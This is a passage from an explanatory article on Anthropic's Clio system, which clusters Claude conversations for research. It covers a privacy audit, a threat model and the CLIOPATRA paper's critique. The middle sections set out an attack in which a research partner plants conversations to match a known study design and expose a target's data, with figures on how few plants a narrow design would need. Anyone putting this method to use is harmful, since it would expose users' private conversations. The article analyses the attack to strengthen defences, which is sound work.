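These clusters were larger than average in all three studies, and more than twice the average size in Stanford's. Anthropic shared most of the clusters about misuse but withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. The percentages combine every reason for a change, so they don't show how often staff found a privacy problem that the automatic checks had missed, which would help measure how well the auditor works.

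Keeping the conversations closed also made mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic's own researchers usually revise a question many times over several weeks, but each new set of results for an outside group would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was an imperfect substitute because its users chat more casually, and some questions that worked there produced misleading clusters on Claude data. Anthropic removed all results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model.

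Anthropic then published the exact results the three groups had received. Anyone can search these labels, including with AI models released later, and Anthropic can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

### What the privacy audit covered

Before publication, Anthropic gave the clusters and a written threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The specialists tried to cause any of the harms in the threat model, which lists four:

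- linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, such as a bankruptcy
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about a small, recognizable group, such as a local religious congregation
- linking a company to secret plans

Anthropic also applies three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. The data should contain no combination of details unique to one person. Nobody should be able to match a person's data with records about them elsewhere, or use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

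The specialists caused none of the four harms. Their one finding was a link between a cluster and an open-source project, which Anthropic doesn't count as a violation because the specialists couldn't connect the project to any particular user. Anthropic considers a private tool unlikely to show up this way, because many unrelated people would have to use it and the studies excluded business customers. It still plans to try the specialists' method on future data before publishing that data.

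The audit is good evidence about what a skilled outsider could learn from these labels in 2026, but weaker evidence about future releases, which will use other questions and samples. Anthropic has also updated the threat model since the audit, so the published version isn't exactly the one the specialists worked with.

### A researcher who also plants conversations

In its threat model, Anthropic treats the person who plants conversations and the dishonest researcher as two separate attackers, and considers neither a serious risk. The researcher could only try to hide something in the study's design, which Anthropic expects to catch when it reviews the design or tests it on WildChat.

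The current version of *CLIOPATRA* objects that a researcher in the program, or a friend of one, could know a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. It calls this a "capability and goal pair not considered" in Anthropic's report or in the audit, and argues that wider access gives people the means and a motive to do so.

The objection is right about the gap, because Anthropic's strongest argument against planting is that the attacker doesn't know the question, and a research partner writes it. Neither of Anthropic's checks on researchers would help much, because the study could be respectable. "What health problem did the user ask about?" would pass a review, and a test on WildChat wouldn't reveal the planted conversations because they wouldn't be in that dataset.

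A partner might also be able to guess the timing. Anthropic chose METR's sampling period to include the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare use before and after. Anyone who knew of that plan could have started planting on the day of the release.

An attacker who knows the design still can't ensure that a random sample includes the target's conversation. The same paper argues that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant many conversations, "potentially millions", and cites a threat report by Anthropic as evidence that malicious actors routinely do so. An attacker would need to plant about a million if a study sampled one conversation in 1,000 and required about 1,000 members per cluster. But at that sampling rate, the target's conversation would have only a 0.1% chance of being included, however many others the attacker planted.

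A study's design could remove this protection, though. Suppose Claude had 10 million conversations during the sampling period. A general sample of 250,000 would include one in 40. If the study covered only conversations about health, and 2% of the total qualified, there would be 200,000, and Anthropic could include them all. The target's conversation would then certainly be in the study, and with a minimum of 50, the attacker would need to plant only 49 others.

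Such studies are plausible, because Anthropic advises its partners to filter conversations with a classifier before clustering when they study problems that occur in only some conversations. The attack might fail, because clusters of health conversations alone would be very narrow and many other patients could fit the target's description. *CLIOPATRA* tested its attack only among general WildChat conversations, so its results don't show how these effects would balance.

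The paper recommends that audits assume a stronger attacker than the most practical one. Anthropic could do this by letting the specialists help design a study and plant conversations before it takes the sample. The targets could be volunteers or invented users. Anthropic relied partly on trust with its first partners, because it chose groups it already had relationships with. Relying on trust will be harder if the program grows to include researchers it doesn't know.

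### Government access and user trust

Tamkin and colleagues consulted experts on privacy, safety and civil liberties while developing Clio. The experts raised the question of government access to data, but the paper mentions this in half a sentence and gives no specific answer.

A government would probably learn little from the research version beyond the published results. The safety version would be much more useful. Before the 2024 elections, Anthropic selected political conversations, clustered them and found the accounts behind a cluster. The same steps could produce a list of people who had asked about a protest. A government with the legal power to demand stored conversations could search them without Clio, but with clustering the search takes little work and nobody has to know in advance which words to look for.

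The paper does address the broader worry that someone could use Clio to violate privacy or civil liberties. Anthropic limits who has access, collects only what Clio needs and deletes data according to its retention policies. Deletion is the strongest of these protections against a government, because Anthropic can't hand over data it no longer has. Access rules mainly restrain employees. Anthropic can switch off the minimum cluster size for its own investigations, so a government could order it to do the same for a government investigation.

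Tamkin and colleagues also expect some users to find Clio invasive regardless of its safeguards, and to trust AI assistants less as a result. Their response is to be open about the system. They published its design and limitations, changed parts of it after talking to civil society groups, and released findings about how people use Claude, even though these could help Anthropic's competitors.

That openness made outside criticism possible. *CLIOPATRA* focuses on Clio because it is the only such system documented well enough to test. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have not published details such as their prompts. But publishing a design doesn't get users' permission, and someone who uses Claude for advice about a divorce may never hear of Clio.
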